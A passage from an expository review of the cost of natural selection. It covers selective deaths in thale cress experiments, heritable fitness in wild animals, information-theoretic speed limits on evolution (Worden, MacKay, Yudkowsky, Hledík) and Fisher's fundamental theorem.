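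Reproductive excess limits how many selective deaths a population can afford, but it doesn't tell us how many occur. A fish might lay a million eggs and lose nearly all of them for reasons unrelated to their genes. To estimate the selective deaths, Matheson and colleagues compare each genotype's death rate with that of the genotype that survives best in the same conditions:

selective deaths = Σ nᵢ(dᵢ − d_best)

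Here nᵢ is the starting number of individuals of genotype i, and dᵢ is that genotype's death rate. If the best genotype loses 10 of every 100 seedlings and another loses 70, then 60 of those 70 deaths are selective.

The data come from an experiment with 517 genotypes of thale cress from across Europe. Researchers grew them outdoors in Madrid and Tübingen, watering some pots to match Spanish soil and others to match wetter German soil. Some pots received 30 seeds of one genotype. In the others, the researchers kept a single seedling, chosen at random. Most genotypes had between five and seven pots in each of the eight settings. A 2023 preprint of *Substitution load revisited* gives these percentages of young plants that died selectively:

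| Setting | 30 seeds per pot | One seedling per pot |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid, dry | 96 | 66 |
| Madrid, wet | 56 | 8.5 |
| Tübingen, dry | 63 | 56 |
| Tübingen, wet | 37 | 11 |

The two columns aren't comparable because only the first includes seeds that died before sprouting, but dry conditions raised the share of selective deaths in both. The dry, crowded Madrid pots had the highest share and the smallest excess of seeds, about 260 to 360 per pot. The wet ones had an excess of more than 20,000.

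The final version of *Substitution load revisited*, which puts the highest share at 95 per cent, concludes that Haldane's 10 per cent may be too low. A higher figure would change his limit considerably. If 56 per cent of the young die selectively, each parent needs about 2.3 offspring to replace itself. For alleles that start at a frequency of one in 10,000, Nei and Felsenstein's formula then allows one substitution every 11 generations, compared with one every 97 when each parent needs only 1.1 offspring.

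Matheson and colleagues don't offer a new general limit, because deaths at one stage of life affect the numbers at others. When a mature tree dies, for instance, its seeds are lost but saplings can grow in the gap. Matheson and colleagues also point out that selective deaths never cancel out. An allele that helps seedlings and harms adults may become no more common, even though selection acted at both stages.

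The percentages depend heavily on the best-surviving genotype in each setting. In six of the eight settings, at least one genotype lost no plants, so the method counted every death in the other genotypes as selective. With one seedling per pot, a genotype can easily lose no plants by chance. In wet Madrid, 91.5 per cent of the single seedlings survived. If all 517 genotypes had had that same chance of survival and six pots each, about 300 would have kept all six plants. The method would still have put the selective share at 8.5 per cent, although the true share was zero.

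The preprint corrects for genotypes that ranked highest by luck, but the correction treats the observed survival rates as the true ones, so a genotype with 100% survival gets no correction. In three of the four single-seedling settings, survival rates varied among genotypes about as much as chance alone would produce with six pots per genotype, so those three figures provide little evidence about selection.

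The crowded pots are better evidence, because where only 4 per cent of plants survive on average, all 30 plants of one genotype are unlikely to survive by chance unless their pots were in an unusually good spot. Even if the best genotype's true survival in dry Madrid were only 60 per cent, the selective share would be 56 per cent, still far above Haldane's figure.

The result may not apply to wild populations, because a field of thale cress wouldn't contain genotypes from all over Europe, and mixing good and bad ones could inflate the differences. The preprint tests this by repeating the calculation for every pair of genotypes. Genetically similar pairs gave about the same shares as dissimilar ones, which is reassuring, although even the similar pairs probably differed more than neighbours in a field do.

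Deaths unrelated to genotype also seem to have been rare in the pots. Suppose slugs had first eaten 83 per cent of the seedlings at random, the proportion that died on Darwin's plot. A selective share of 56 per cent among the rest would then be about 10 per cent of the original number, which matches Haldane's guess. Slugs probably prefer some genotypes to others, so the real share would be higher, but the example shows why we need the same measurement in a wild population.

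### Heritable success in wild birds and mammals

Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, looked for selection without trying to classify deaths. They combined 19 studies of wild populations of six bird and nine mammal species. Field workers had followed the populations for 11 to 63 years and recorded how many offspring each of 249,430 individuals had in its lifetime, including the many that died young and left none.

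Because the researchers knew how the animals were related, they could estimate how much of the variation in reproductive success was due to genetic differences that parents pass on to their offspring. They accounted for other reasons relatives might do equally well, such as having the same mother or being born in a good year. The result is the additive genetic variance in relative fitness. According to a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher, it equals the proportional increase in average fitness that selection alone would cause in one generation.

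Heritable variation in fitness averaged 0.185 across populations, equivalent to a fitness increase of 18.5 per cent per generation. This was about twice the average of earlier estimates. The median was 0.10, and values ranged from 0.003 to about 0.5. Only about half of the populations showed clear evidence of any such variation. In the others, selection may have been weak or the data too noisy to detect it.

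On average, only about 3 per cent of the total variation in fitness was heritable, which fits what Snyder and colleagues found about luck. The other 97 per cent includes differences between mothers and between years as well as luck. Even so, a jay or a deer that leaves no young is much more likely to have been unlucky than to have had bad genes.

If average fitness in a stable population rose by 10 per cent every generation and nothing opposed it, the gains would compound, and the population would multiply by about 2.6 in four generations (1.1 × 1.21 × 1.33 × 1.46). None of the 19 populations grew exponentially. Bonnet and colleagues infer that something must have cancelled the gains, such as harmful mutations, immigrants with less suitable genes or a worsening environment. Selection seems to have been raising fitness in many of these populations while other processes lowered it. If so, without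 selection they would have grown more slowly or shrunk.

The study doesn't show which traits selection was favouring. With a variance of 0.185, a trait of typical heritability (0.3) could change by at most √(0.185 × 0.3), or 0.24 standard deviations, per generation. Biologists rarely see traits in wild populations change by more than 0.03. Selection may be making small changes to many traits at once, or the environment may be hiding genetic changes. We know what birds are selecting for when they hunt moths on blackened trees, but for most of these populations we know only that success runs in families to some extent, after allowing for the other reasons why it might.

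Matheson and colleagues suggest that variances of this kind could help to estimate the share of selective deaths. Suppose fitness differences due to genes follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.10. The best of 1,000 animals should then have about twice the average fitness. Compared with that animal's genotype, the average animal loses about half its potential young to selective deaths, counting young that are never born. This is rough, because fitness needn't follow a bell curve, but it suggests that selection could account for a large share of deaths even if only 3 per cent of the variation in success is heritable. Both can be true because the share of deaths is measured against one exceptional animal, while the 3 per cent refers to variation among all the animals.

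### Do the losers' deaths cost anyone anything?

The geneticist's cost of selection does not measure suffering. A thale cress seed that rots in the ground counts as a death, and so does an egg that a less fertile bird never lays, though neither suffers. If a fox kills a hare that was no slower than its neighbours, the hare may suffer greatly without adding to the cost of selection. Where crowding would kill most of the young anyway, selection may add no deaths.

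In July 1856 Darwin wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that a devil's chaplain could write quite a book on the "clumsy, wasteful, blundering low & horridly cruel works of nature". Waste and cruelty don't always occur together. Pollen that lands on bare rock is wasted without any cruelty, and wasp larvae that eat a caterpillar alive waste very little of it.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment. He treated feelings as incentives that evolved because enjoyment rewards success and suffering punishes failure. An animal's motivation depends on the gap between the two, but feelings use up resources, so selection should favour producing the gap with as few resources as possible. Since most animals fail, that means mild suffering for the many that fail and intense enjoyment for the few that succeed. Ng assumed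 that each further unit of feeling takes more resources than the last, and concluded that total suffering would exceed total enjoyment.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the 1995 model, and the corrected model gives no definite answer. A simplified version shows why. Suppose 99 animals fail for every one that succeeds, and a feeling of strength x uses x² units of resources. In the most efficient arrangement, the winner's enjoyment is 99 times as strong as each loser's suffering, so total enjoyment equals total suffering. If the feeling uses x³ units instead, the winner's enjoyment is only about 10 times as strong, and total suffering is about 10 times total enjoyment. If it uses x^1.5 units, total enjoyment is 99 times total suffering. All three cases fit Ng's assumption that each extra unit of feeling uses more resources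 than the last, so that assumption can't settle whether suffering exceeds enjoyment, and nobody knows how much a feeling really uses.

Groff and Ng also found that a higher rate of failure can raise or lower average welfare, depending on the species. We therefore can't infer that life in the wild is mostly miserable from the number of animals that fail alone.

In his autobiography, Darwin judged that happiness "decidedly prevails", though he admitted that this would be very hard to prove. He argued that long-continued pain depresses an animal and makes it less active, while pleasure can continue without that effect, so selection should produce animals that pleasure usually guides. This is a reasonable argument about animals that live for a while, but it gives little reason to think happiness prevails for those that die on their first day. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal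 Welfare*, also challenge the view that suffering dominates. They think wild animals may often have good lives, but that both sides are relying on intuition until biologists develop better ways to measure welfare in the wild.

Part of the disagreement is over what to count. For every loggerhead that lives to breed, about 1,100 die first. That number overstates how many suffer, because some die as eggs, before they can feel anything. Even if all 1,100 were conscious and each took an hour to die, that would be 46 days of dying for each turtle that lives at least 22 years. An hour in a shark's jaws might still outweigh many days of swimming, and a hatchling might feel much less than an adult, but we can't settle either question by counting survivors.

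## Information theory: how much selection can learn from deaths

A count of deaths also doesn't show how much the deaths changed the population's genes. Since the 1960s, biologists have tried to measure genetic change in bits, the unit engineers use to measure the information in messages, and to work out how many bits a population can gain from a given number of deaths. Their answers range from a fraction of a bit per generation to thousands.

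### Sixteen offspring and two survivors

One bit is the information gained by halving the possibilities. Suppose that each pair of parents has 16 offspring and 2 of them survive to breed. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so the deaths provide at most 3 bits. With n offspring per pair in a population of constant size, the maximum is log₂(n/2) bits, which is 1 bit for a pair with four offspring. These figures are maximums because they assume that genes decide every death, and deaths that happen at random provide no information.

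Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, reached a similar figure by a different method. He defined the information in a genetic change as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. An allele carried by one individual in a million has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a randomly chosen individual, so when everyone has it, the population has gained log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. By Haldane's count, the same substitution in a haploid population of size N takes 13.8N selective deaths, which gives 1.44 bits per N deaths. This ratio is the same for any starting frequency because the bits and the deaths are both proportional to the logarithm of that frequency.

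Kimura put selective deaths at 0.199 of the population per generation, which gives 0.29 bits. At one generation a year, a lineage would have gained about 140 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. Kimura's own estimate was of the order of 100 million.

Robert Worden published the best-known version of the limit in 1995, and he restates and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He counts only information that shows in the organism. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while everyone in another species has blue eyes, the second species has one more bit. It also has one more bit if its members' weights vary by 5 kilograms around the average and the first species' weights vary by 10. Worden argues that a species can't gain more than about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run, with or without sex. That limit covers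 all its traits together, so a single organ such as the brain typically gains a small fraction of a bit per generation.

His limit allows short bursts of rapid evolution. If a mole's genes still contained the instructions for eyes and a single gene had switched them off, its descendants could regain eyes in a few generations.

### MacKay's model with sex

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay contradicted Worden with a simple model. Each individual has a genome of G sites, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, then the less fit half dies. Worden's formula limits the information gained from this selection to 1 bit per generation. MacKay found that a population relying on mutation alone gains up to about 1 bit per generation, but when recombination reshuffles the parents' genes, the gain is of the order of √G bits. For a genome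 of 100 million sites, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

Maynard Smith's reply to Kimura used the same arithmetic, with 100 genes. If each individual has 10,000 sites set at random, the average number of good sites is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, and the better half average about 5,040. Their children have the same average, but recombination spreads them out again, so the next cull can achieve nearly as much. Without recombination, children are copies of their parents apart from new mutations. After a few culls, little remains except copies of the best individuals, and further progress depends on new mutations.

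This doesn't mean that the population has gained 40 bits. The computer engineer Wei Dai posed a relevant puzzle in the comments on Yudkowsky (2007), *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Alice is taking a true-or-false test with 10,000 questions and has no idea of the answers. Bob has stolen the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score is 5,000.5. If he instead tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer to every question, her expected score is about 5,040. One bit can add about 40 correct answers because neither of them knows which questions she will get right.

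A definition of information that handles this case comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare the probability ψ of each outcome under selection with its probability φ in a population that evolves without selection, and add up the differences:

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

At a site with two alleles that are equally likely without selection, D is 0 if selection doesn't change the odds and 1 bit if it makes the good allele certain. If selection raises the good allele's probability from 50 to 50.4 per cent, as the first cull does in the example, D is only about 0.00005 bits. Over 10,000 such sites, the total is about half a bit.

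So MacKay's 40 good alleles and Worden's limit of 1 bit are compatible in the first generation, but they don't stay compatible. The figures below apply Hledík's measure to later culls in the same model, assuming that reshuffling makes the sites independent again each time.

| Share of good alleles before the cull | Good alleles gained per individual | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 0.5 |
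| 60% | 39 | 23 |
| 75% | 35 | 55 |
| 90% | 24 | 76 |

The gains in bits grow because each cull pushes the alleles further in the same direction as earlier culls. A large population would need a few hundred generations to make nearly all 10,000 sites good, gaining tens of bits per generation on average. In MacKay's model, selection therefore exceeds the 1-bit limit even under a strict definition of information.

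### Worden's reply

Worden has two objections to the model. One is that MacKay never defines information properly, because his count of good sites requires an observer who already knows which sites are good. This is a reasonable complaint about the figure of 40, but it isn't enough to defend the speed limit. If each site controlled a separate visible trait, Worden's own measure would give the figures in the last column of the table.

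His other objection is that fitness isn't a sum. A protein works only if its chain of amino acids folds correctly, and nobody thinks a good site in one part of the chain can fully make up for a bad one in another. The chemical reactions that release energy in a cell form a cycle, and each needs its own enzyme. In an eye or a brain, the parts have to fit together. Worden says fitness is at least a product, so if any factor is zero, fitness is zero.

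MacKay's result needs most good alleles to help whatever the rest of the genome contains, but it doesn't need fitness to be a sum. If every good allele multiplied fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good alleles would still be the fittest, and a cull of the worse half would remove the same individuals. MacKay also tried a model in which some sites acted in pairs, and the gain was still of the order of √G. Alleles that make the whole organism fail, and so multiply its fitness by zero, would matter a great deal if they were common, but they are unlikely to be among those that vary in a healthy population.

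Cohen and Kessler, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, found a result similar to MacKay's using a model of bacteria that take up DNA from their surroundings. Their model also treats fitness as a sum, so the result supports MacKay's arithmetic but does not address Worden's argument.

Worden also gives the example of a new organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Only about one individual in a trillion would have all 40 bits right by chance, so the organ has to evolve in stages. Suppose there are ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. One individual in 16 has the first stage by chance, and that stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. All ten stages take 1,300 generations, at a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. He can think of no way for sex to speed this up.

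If the stages don't depend on one another, all ten could spread during the same 130 generations, because recombination would bring them together in the same individuals. By the same arithmetic, a hundred independent changes of that size, in different parts of the body, would add about 3 bits per generation, three times Worden's limit for a species with four offspring per pair. Individuals would typically differ in fitness by about 10 per cent meanwhile, which isn't extreme. Worden is right about a single complex organ whose parts must evolve in order, but he hasn't shown that the same is true of all of a species' traits at once.

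Worden's conclusions about people depend on this. He estimates that animal brains have gained at most 10 million bits of design in 100 million generations, and that the rapid growth of the human brain took less than 1 per cent of that time. He infers that we share about 99 per cent of our brain design with other primates, and that language must be built mostly from older abilities. The speed limit is weak evidence for these conclusions, though they may well be true.

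### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

In his 2007 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used Worden's limit for a bolder calculation. He argued that mammals have roughly 1 bit of selection per generation, and that most of it is used to remove harmful mutations. Copying errors change about one DNA base in 100 million per generation. In the long run, selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as they arise, and he assumed that removing each one takes one death. A mutation that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before killing one, so it causes one death, just as an immediately lethal mutation does. Every base that matters would then need the same amount of selection to protect it, regardless of how harmful a change to it would be. Yudkowsky concluded that 1 bit of selection could protect at most 100 million bases. At 2 bits per base,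 the meaningful part of the human genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

This is a limit on how much information a population can keep, whereas Kimura, Worden and MacKay were arguing about how fast it can gain it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson at first confused the two. He objected in the comments that DNA copies and rearranges itself, so a genome could contain far more working bases than selection had ever chosen. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of a gene that duplicates and whose two copies then take on different functions. But he pointed out that copying errors would damage both copies, so selection would have to protect both. Aaronson accepted this and withdrew the objection.

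Yudkowsky then wrote a short program to check his argument, and the results contradicted it. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, and the better half of the children survived. With a one-in-ten chance of error at each site, he expected the population to keep about 10 good sites, but it kept about 20. Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster, with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 sites, and found that the number of good sites a population could keep was proportional to 1/μ² rather than 1/μ, where μ is the error rate. At an error rate of 0.005, the original argument allows about 200 good sites, but the population kept 947. When another reader removed sexual reproduction from the program, the population kept only about a third as many good sites, and the number became proportional to 1/μ.

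Yudkowsky explains the mistake in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Even if each mutation leads to a death, the same death can remove many mutations. At his error rate, a genome of 3 billion bases acquires 30 new mutations per generation. Suppose all of them are harmful, and individuals carry 1,400 harmful mutations on average, scattered independently. The standard deviation is then about 37, and the half of the population with the fewest mutations carries about 30 fewer per genome than the average. Culling the other half therefore removes about 30 mutations per genome, as many as arrive each generation. The whole genome could be meaningful, but individuals would still carry an average of 1,400 harmful mutations.

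The programs used truncation selection, which *Efficiency of truncation selection* (Crow and Kimura, 1979) describes as the most efficient kind of directional selection. Selection in the wild is much less efficient because of luck. In the wild birds and mammals that Bonnet and colleagues studied, only about 3 per cent of the variation in reproductive success was heritable. If the same were true in the programs, culling half the population would remove only about a sixth as many mutations (the square root of 0.03 is 0.17).

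Yudkowsky added a warning to his post advising readers not to cite the calculation. He still thought some limit exists, partly because the Human Genome Project had found only about 25,000 protein-coding genes. This is weak evidence, because a small set of proteins can build very different bodies depending on when and where cells make them, and the DNA that controls this is mostly outside those genes.

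### Hledík's bound on the gain

By the time Hledík and colleagues took up the problem, biologists knew that the old limits could fail but had no general one to put in their place. Their bound has two ingredients besides the population size N. One is k, the number of parents whose selection counts for each offspring: 1 without sex, and 2 if selection affects both parents. The other is the cost C, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce:

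C = Σ x w log₂ w

Here x is the share of the population that has a given genotype, and w is that genotype's relative fitness. For the family of 16 with 2 survivors, suppose that genes alone pick out the surviving eighth. Those individuals have a relative fitness of 8 and everyone else has 0, so C is 1/8 × 8 × log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Killing the worse half of a population gives 1 bit. Worden's limit on the gain thus reappears as the cost, and the new limit on the gain is much higher:

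gain in D per generation ≤ kNC

The factor of N appears because selection influences the choice of every parent. In a sexually reproducing population of 1,000, producing the next generation takes 2,000 choices of a parent, and each can contribute up to C bits. MacKay's tens of bits per generation are well within this bound. The same formula limits breeders and programmers to kC bits for each individual they test.

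Hledík and colleagues apply their measure to the population's mixture of genotypes, to a single genotype and to the visible organism. The information in the organism can't exceed that in the genotype, which can't exceed that in the population, so a limit on the population's information also limits the other two. Some of the disagreement between Worden and MacKay arises because Worden measures information in organisms and MacKay measures it in genomes. A genome could gain many bits while the organism gains few, for instance if several genotypes produce the same organism.

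### Why weak selection is cheaper

Without selection, a new allele in one member of a haploid population of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Its spread is certain only if the carrier alone reproduces. That gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and the cost of selection, C, is also 6.6 for that generation, so the population gains 1 bit per unit of C. If a slight advantage instead raises the allele's chance from 1 to 2 per cent, the gain is only about 0.006 bits, but C is far smaller still. As selection weakens, the gain approaches 100 bits per unit of C, or N bits in a population of N.

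Strong selection is inefficient because it affects how an allele spreads as well as whether it does. An allele already carried by 90 of 100 individuals will probably take over anyway, so killing off the other 10 through strong selection mostly makes that happen sooner. Hledík and colleagues found that considerably less selection is needed overall if it weakens as the allele becomes common.

This does not contradict Haldane's finding that the strength of selection hardly affects the number of deaths, because the two calculations measure different costs. Haldane counted how far everyone falls short of the best type, while C depends on the variance in fitness, which is proportional to the square of the advantage s when s is small. The allele also spreads at a rate proportional to s, so the total cost of taking it from rare to universal is about s/(2 ln 2). An advantage of 10 per cent gives 0.07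 and an advantage of 1 per cent gives 0.007, although Haldane's count of deaths is nearly the same for both. The definition of cost therefore matters as much as the definition of information. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2022) study the cost in *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection*.

Weak selection is also cheaper for keeping information. When selection is strong, it removes each harmful mutation as soon as it appears, and a population can keep about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost. At Yudkowsky's error rate, that is about 70 million bits, of the same order as his limit. His argument was therefore roughly right for sites under strong selection. Under weak selection, the figure rises to

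N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)]

For a population of 10,000 with the same error rate, this is about a trillion bits per unit of cost, far more than the human genome can hold.

Hledík and colleagues checked the formula with a simulation of 40 haploid individuals with 1,000 sites each. Each site had a good and a bad allele, each good allele raised fitness by 1 per cent, and parents reshuffled their genes freely. In a population this small, chance often overrides a 1 per cent advantage. The individuals began with about 500 good alleles each. The simulation ran for 5,000 generations, then for another 200,000 to measure the long-run average. In the long run, each site held 0.088 bits, meaning the good allele was present about 67 per cent of the time. Although no single site reliably carried the good allele, the 1,000 sites together held 88 bits, about as much information as an event with a 1 in 3 × 10²⁶ chance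 of happening.

The cost was 0.0012 bits per generation, so the population kept about 71,000 bits per unit of cost. The formula for weak selection predicts 74,000, while the formula for strong selection predicts about 1,400. The variance in relative fitness was 0.0017, about a hundredth of the average heritable variance that Bonnet and colleagues estimated in wild animals. Many real traits, such as height, depend on large numbers of sites with tiny effects, so a genome could hold a lot of useful information at sites where biologists can't detect any selection.

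In other simulations, with 10,000 sites, a population without recombination kept less information at any given cost of selection. Under very strong selection, populations lost so much variation that recombination hardly helped. Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit on gaining information but not on keeping it, and they don't know whether any other form of selection could do better.

They also calculate that a population of 10,000 could in theory gain 600 million bits, equivalent to a tenth of the human genome, in about a million generations at a cost of 0.03 per generation. They think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection must have been strong, and selection that changes direction reverses earlier changes, as it did when clean air returned to the peppered moths' woods. We can conclude from the bound that a shortage of deaths need not have limited the rate to 1 bit per generation,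 but we can't infer the actual rate from it.

### Counting the sites that matter

A simpler way to measure the information in a genome is to count the sites where a change does harm and allow 2 bits for each. Peck and Waxman (2025) apply this method to humans in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, though they don't trust it. The human genome takes about 700 megabytes to store, and selection protects at least 7 per cent of it, which gives 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books. That is nearly twice Yudkowsky's limit.

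Their reason is that genes interact, which is also the basis of Worden's case against MacKay. Suppose a population of bacteria starts with a random genome of 5 million sites and accepts helpful single-site changes until none remain. If the sites don't interact, about three quarters of them have to change, and the population always reaches the best possible genome. If every site affects the value of every other, the population gets stuck after about 17 improvements. Any single change would then do harm, so counting two bits for each site where a change is harmful gives 10 million bits. Yet selection has altered at most about 17 sites, and the rest are still random.

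Hledík's measure avoids this mistake because it depends on how differently the genome could have turned out. Populations that started from other random genomes would have got stuck at other sequences, so selection would hardly have made any particular sequence more likely. Real genomes fall between the two extremes, and where they fall matters more to the argument between Worden and MacKay than the definition of a bit does. Recombination can combine useful alleles quickly if most of them help in most genomes, but if most help only alongside particular other alleles, it will often separate them from those alleles.

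Peck and Waxman propose a measure called reproductive information. Someone who knew the fitness of every possible type of organism in a place, but had never heard of natural selection, would have no reason to expect one type there more than another. If she learned the theory, she would expect the fitter types, such as plants that survive drought in a desert. Reproductive information is how much this reduces her uncertainty about which type she will find. The measure also works in reverse, since finding a cactus is evidence that the place is dry.

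Biologists could sort organisms by visible traits instead of genotypes, or sort whole groups such as ant colonies, to measure how much information selection has created at each level. Using these broader types also makes the measure practical, because nobody could list the fitness of every genotype. For a bacterium with 5 million sites, the number of possible genomes has more than 3 million digits.

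## Optimisation theory: whether selection maximises anything

In the simplest models, fitter types keep replacing less fit ones until a population's average fitness can go no higher, but in some other models selection drives average fitness down. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured the rise as a population climbing a hill, with height standing for fitness. Many people still think of natural selection this way, and it is the usual reason for calling it a form of optimisation.

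### Two types with fixed fitness

The calculation for the moths near Cambridge multiplied the share of dark moths by their relative fitness to get the next year's share. This rule is the replicator equation:

q′ = q × w / w̄

Here q is a type's share of the population, w is its fitness, w̄ is the population's average fitness, and q′ is the type's share in the next generation. The equation assumes that offspring belong to the same type as their parents.

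Suppose two types are equally common, and members of one leave 1.0 offspring on average while members of the other leave 1.1. Average fitness is 1.05. In the next generation, the fitter type's share rises to 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or 52.4 per cent, and average fitness rises to about 1.0524.

That rise of 0.0024 equals the variance in fitness divided by the average. Each type is 0.05 away from the average, so the variance is 0.0025, and 0.0025 / 1.05 is 0.0024. The same rule holds for any number of types with fixed fitnesses. The new average is Σqw²/w̄, and subtracting the old one leaves

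(Σqw² − w̄²) / w̄ = variance / w̄

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall under these assumptions. It rises fastest when both types are common. Once the fitter type makes up 99 per cent of the population, the gain per generation is only about 0.0001, and when the other type has gone, the average stays at 1.1. The population then consists entirely of the fittest type that was present at the start, which needn't be the fittest possible.

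Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, gives a more general formula from the geneticist George Price. Selection changes the average of any inherited trait by the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness. If the fitter type weighs 12 grams and the other weighs 10, the covariance is 0.05 and average weight rises by 0.048 grams. The formula gives the same answer whether the extra weight causes the extra offspring or just accompanies them. It would describe the colour and the size of the balls in Sober's toy equally well, so it can't be used to determine which of them caused the result.

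### What Fisher's theorem leaves out

R. A. Fisher published a more ambitious version in 1930 as his "fundamental theorem of natural selection". According to the theorem, the rate of increase in a species' fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. Fisher measured fitness as a rate of growth in continuous time, so he didn't need to divide by average fitness. He meant only the additive part of the variance, which is calculated by adding up the average effect of each allele, because sexual parents pass on alleles and not whole genotypes. He compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics and said it held "the supreme position among the biological sciences".

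For forty years most geneticists thought Fisher's theorem described the total change in average fitness, and they could prove that version only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher had been right but almost impossible to understand. He read the theorem as covering only the part of the change due to natural selection.

To separate that part from the rest, Price wrote average fitness as

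M = ΣbQ

where Q is the frequency of an allele, b is its average effect on fitness, and the sum runs over all alleles. Selection changes the frequencies. If we let them change but keep every b at its old value, the resulting change in M is the part that Fisher's theorem describes, and it always equals the additive variance. The effects also change, however, and whatever this adds or takes away belongs to what Fisher called the environment. He used the word very broadly. It included the weather, other species and crowding, but also interactions between an organism's own genes.

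Price wrote that natural selection always improves a species' fitness "to live under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Those conditions have since changed, partly because of the selection itself. Price thought average fitness was "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase".

Fisher knew that average fitness can't keep rising for long. A population that grew by just 1 per cent per generation would be 10⁴³ times as large after 10,000 generations. He gave a separate equation for the total change:

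dM/dt = W − D − M/C

W is the additive variance, D is the rate at which the environment gets worse, and M/C is the effect of crowding, with C a constant. The three terms balance when M = C(W − D), so a species that adapts slightly faster than its environment gets worse will grow slowly in numbers instead of becoming ever fitter. This fits the wild populations that Bonnet and colleagues studied, where heritable variation in fitness didn't lead to exponential growth.

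Price concluded that the theorem was correct but less important than Fisher had believed. He objected mainly that the standard of fitness shifts from moment to moment, and he hoped someone would find a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard. He also thought Fisher's result was probably the most that anyone had correctly said about increases in fitness under realistic conditions.

The theorem therefore can't support Wright's picture of a population climbing a hill. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that biologists were wrong to treat Wright's and Fisher's ideas as rival answers to one question. Wright was modelling in detail how real populations change, while Fisher isolated a single component of that change, which would be the same even if the population's average fitness were collapsing.

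### Defectors and broken combinations

A population of this kind is easy to construct. Suppose animals meet in pairs, and that each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each. If only one of the pair cooperates, it leaves none and the defector leaves 5. Two defectors leave 1 each. Game theorists call this set of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. If the animals meet at random and offspring behave as their parents did, fitness depends on how common cooperators are:

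| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 (for a lone newcomer) | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | 0 (for a lone newcomer) | 1 | 1 |

Defectors always leave more offspring than cooperators, so they spread until no cooperators remain. Average fitness falls at every step, from 3 to 1.

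Fisher's theorem still holds. When 90 per cent of the animals cooperate, the variance in fitness is 0.325, and dividing by the average of 2.89 gives a rise of 0.11. If both types had gone on leaving as many offspring as before, the average would have risen to 3.00 in the next generation. But the share of cooperators has dropped to 84 per cent, so every animal is less likely to meet one. This takes 0.19 off the 3.00, and the average falls to 2.82. Fisher would have attributed the loss to the environment, which here consists entirely of the other members of the population.

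Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. For example, a tree that outgrows its neighbours in a wood gets more light, but when every tree is tall, each gets about as much light as when they were all short and must also maintain a large trunk.

Average fitness can fall even when each genotype's fitness is fixed. The statistician Patrick Moran showed this in 1964 for organisms with two interacting genes. It happens because sex breaks up good combinations of genes, so it can't happen with only one gene and random mating.

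As a simplified example, suppose that in a haploid species, AB and ab individuals have a fitness of 1.1, while Ab and aB individuals have a fitness of 1.0. The population starts as half AB and half ab, so its average fitness is 1.1. If individuals mate at random, half of the matings pair an AB with an ab, and free reshuffling gives half of their offspring a mismatched pair. A quarter of the next generation is therefore Ab or aB, and average fitness drops to 1.075. It keeps falling to about 1.05 and stays there until chance makes one of the good combinations more common than the other. That combination can then take over and bring the average back to 1.1.

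The theorem describes none of this fall. AB and ab are equally fit, so at the start there is no variance in fitness for selection to act on. Fisher attributes the whole loss to the environment, even though the weather, the neighbours and the food supply could all have stayed the same.

### Selection as steepest ascent

When fitnesses are fixed and offspring resemble their parents, average fitness rises, and selection is precisely related to the optimisation algorithms that engineers use. Many of these algorithms follow a gradient, the direction in which some quantity increases fastest. That direction depends on how we measure distance.

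Suppose one type goes from 1 to 2 per cent of a population, and in another population a type goes from 50 to 51 per cent. Both gain one percentage point. But a statistician would need a sample about 25 times as large to detect the second change as reliably as the first. A measure called the Fisher information metric builds this in, by defining the squared length of a small change as

Σ (dp)² / p

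where dp is the change in a type's share p. By this measure the rarer type has moved about five times as far.

Of all small changes of equal length, the one that raises average fitness most changes each type's share p in proportion to p(f − F), where f is the type's growth rate and F is the population's average growth rate. This is the continuous form of the replicator equation, so selection with fixed fitnesses moves a population in the direction of steepest ascent under this measure of distance. Mathematicians call that direction the natural gradient.

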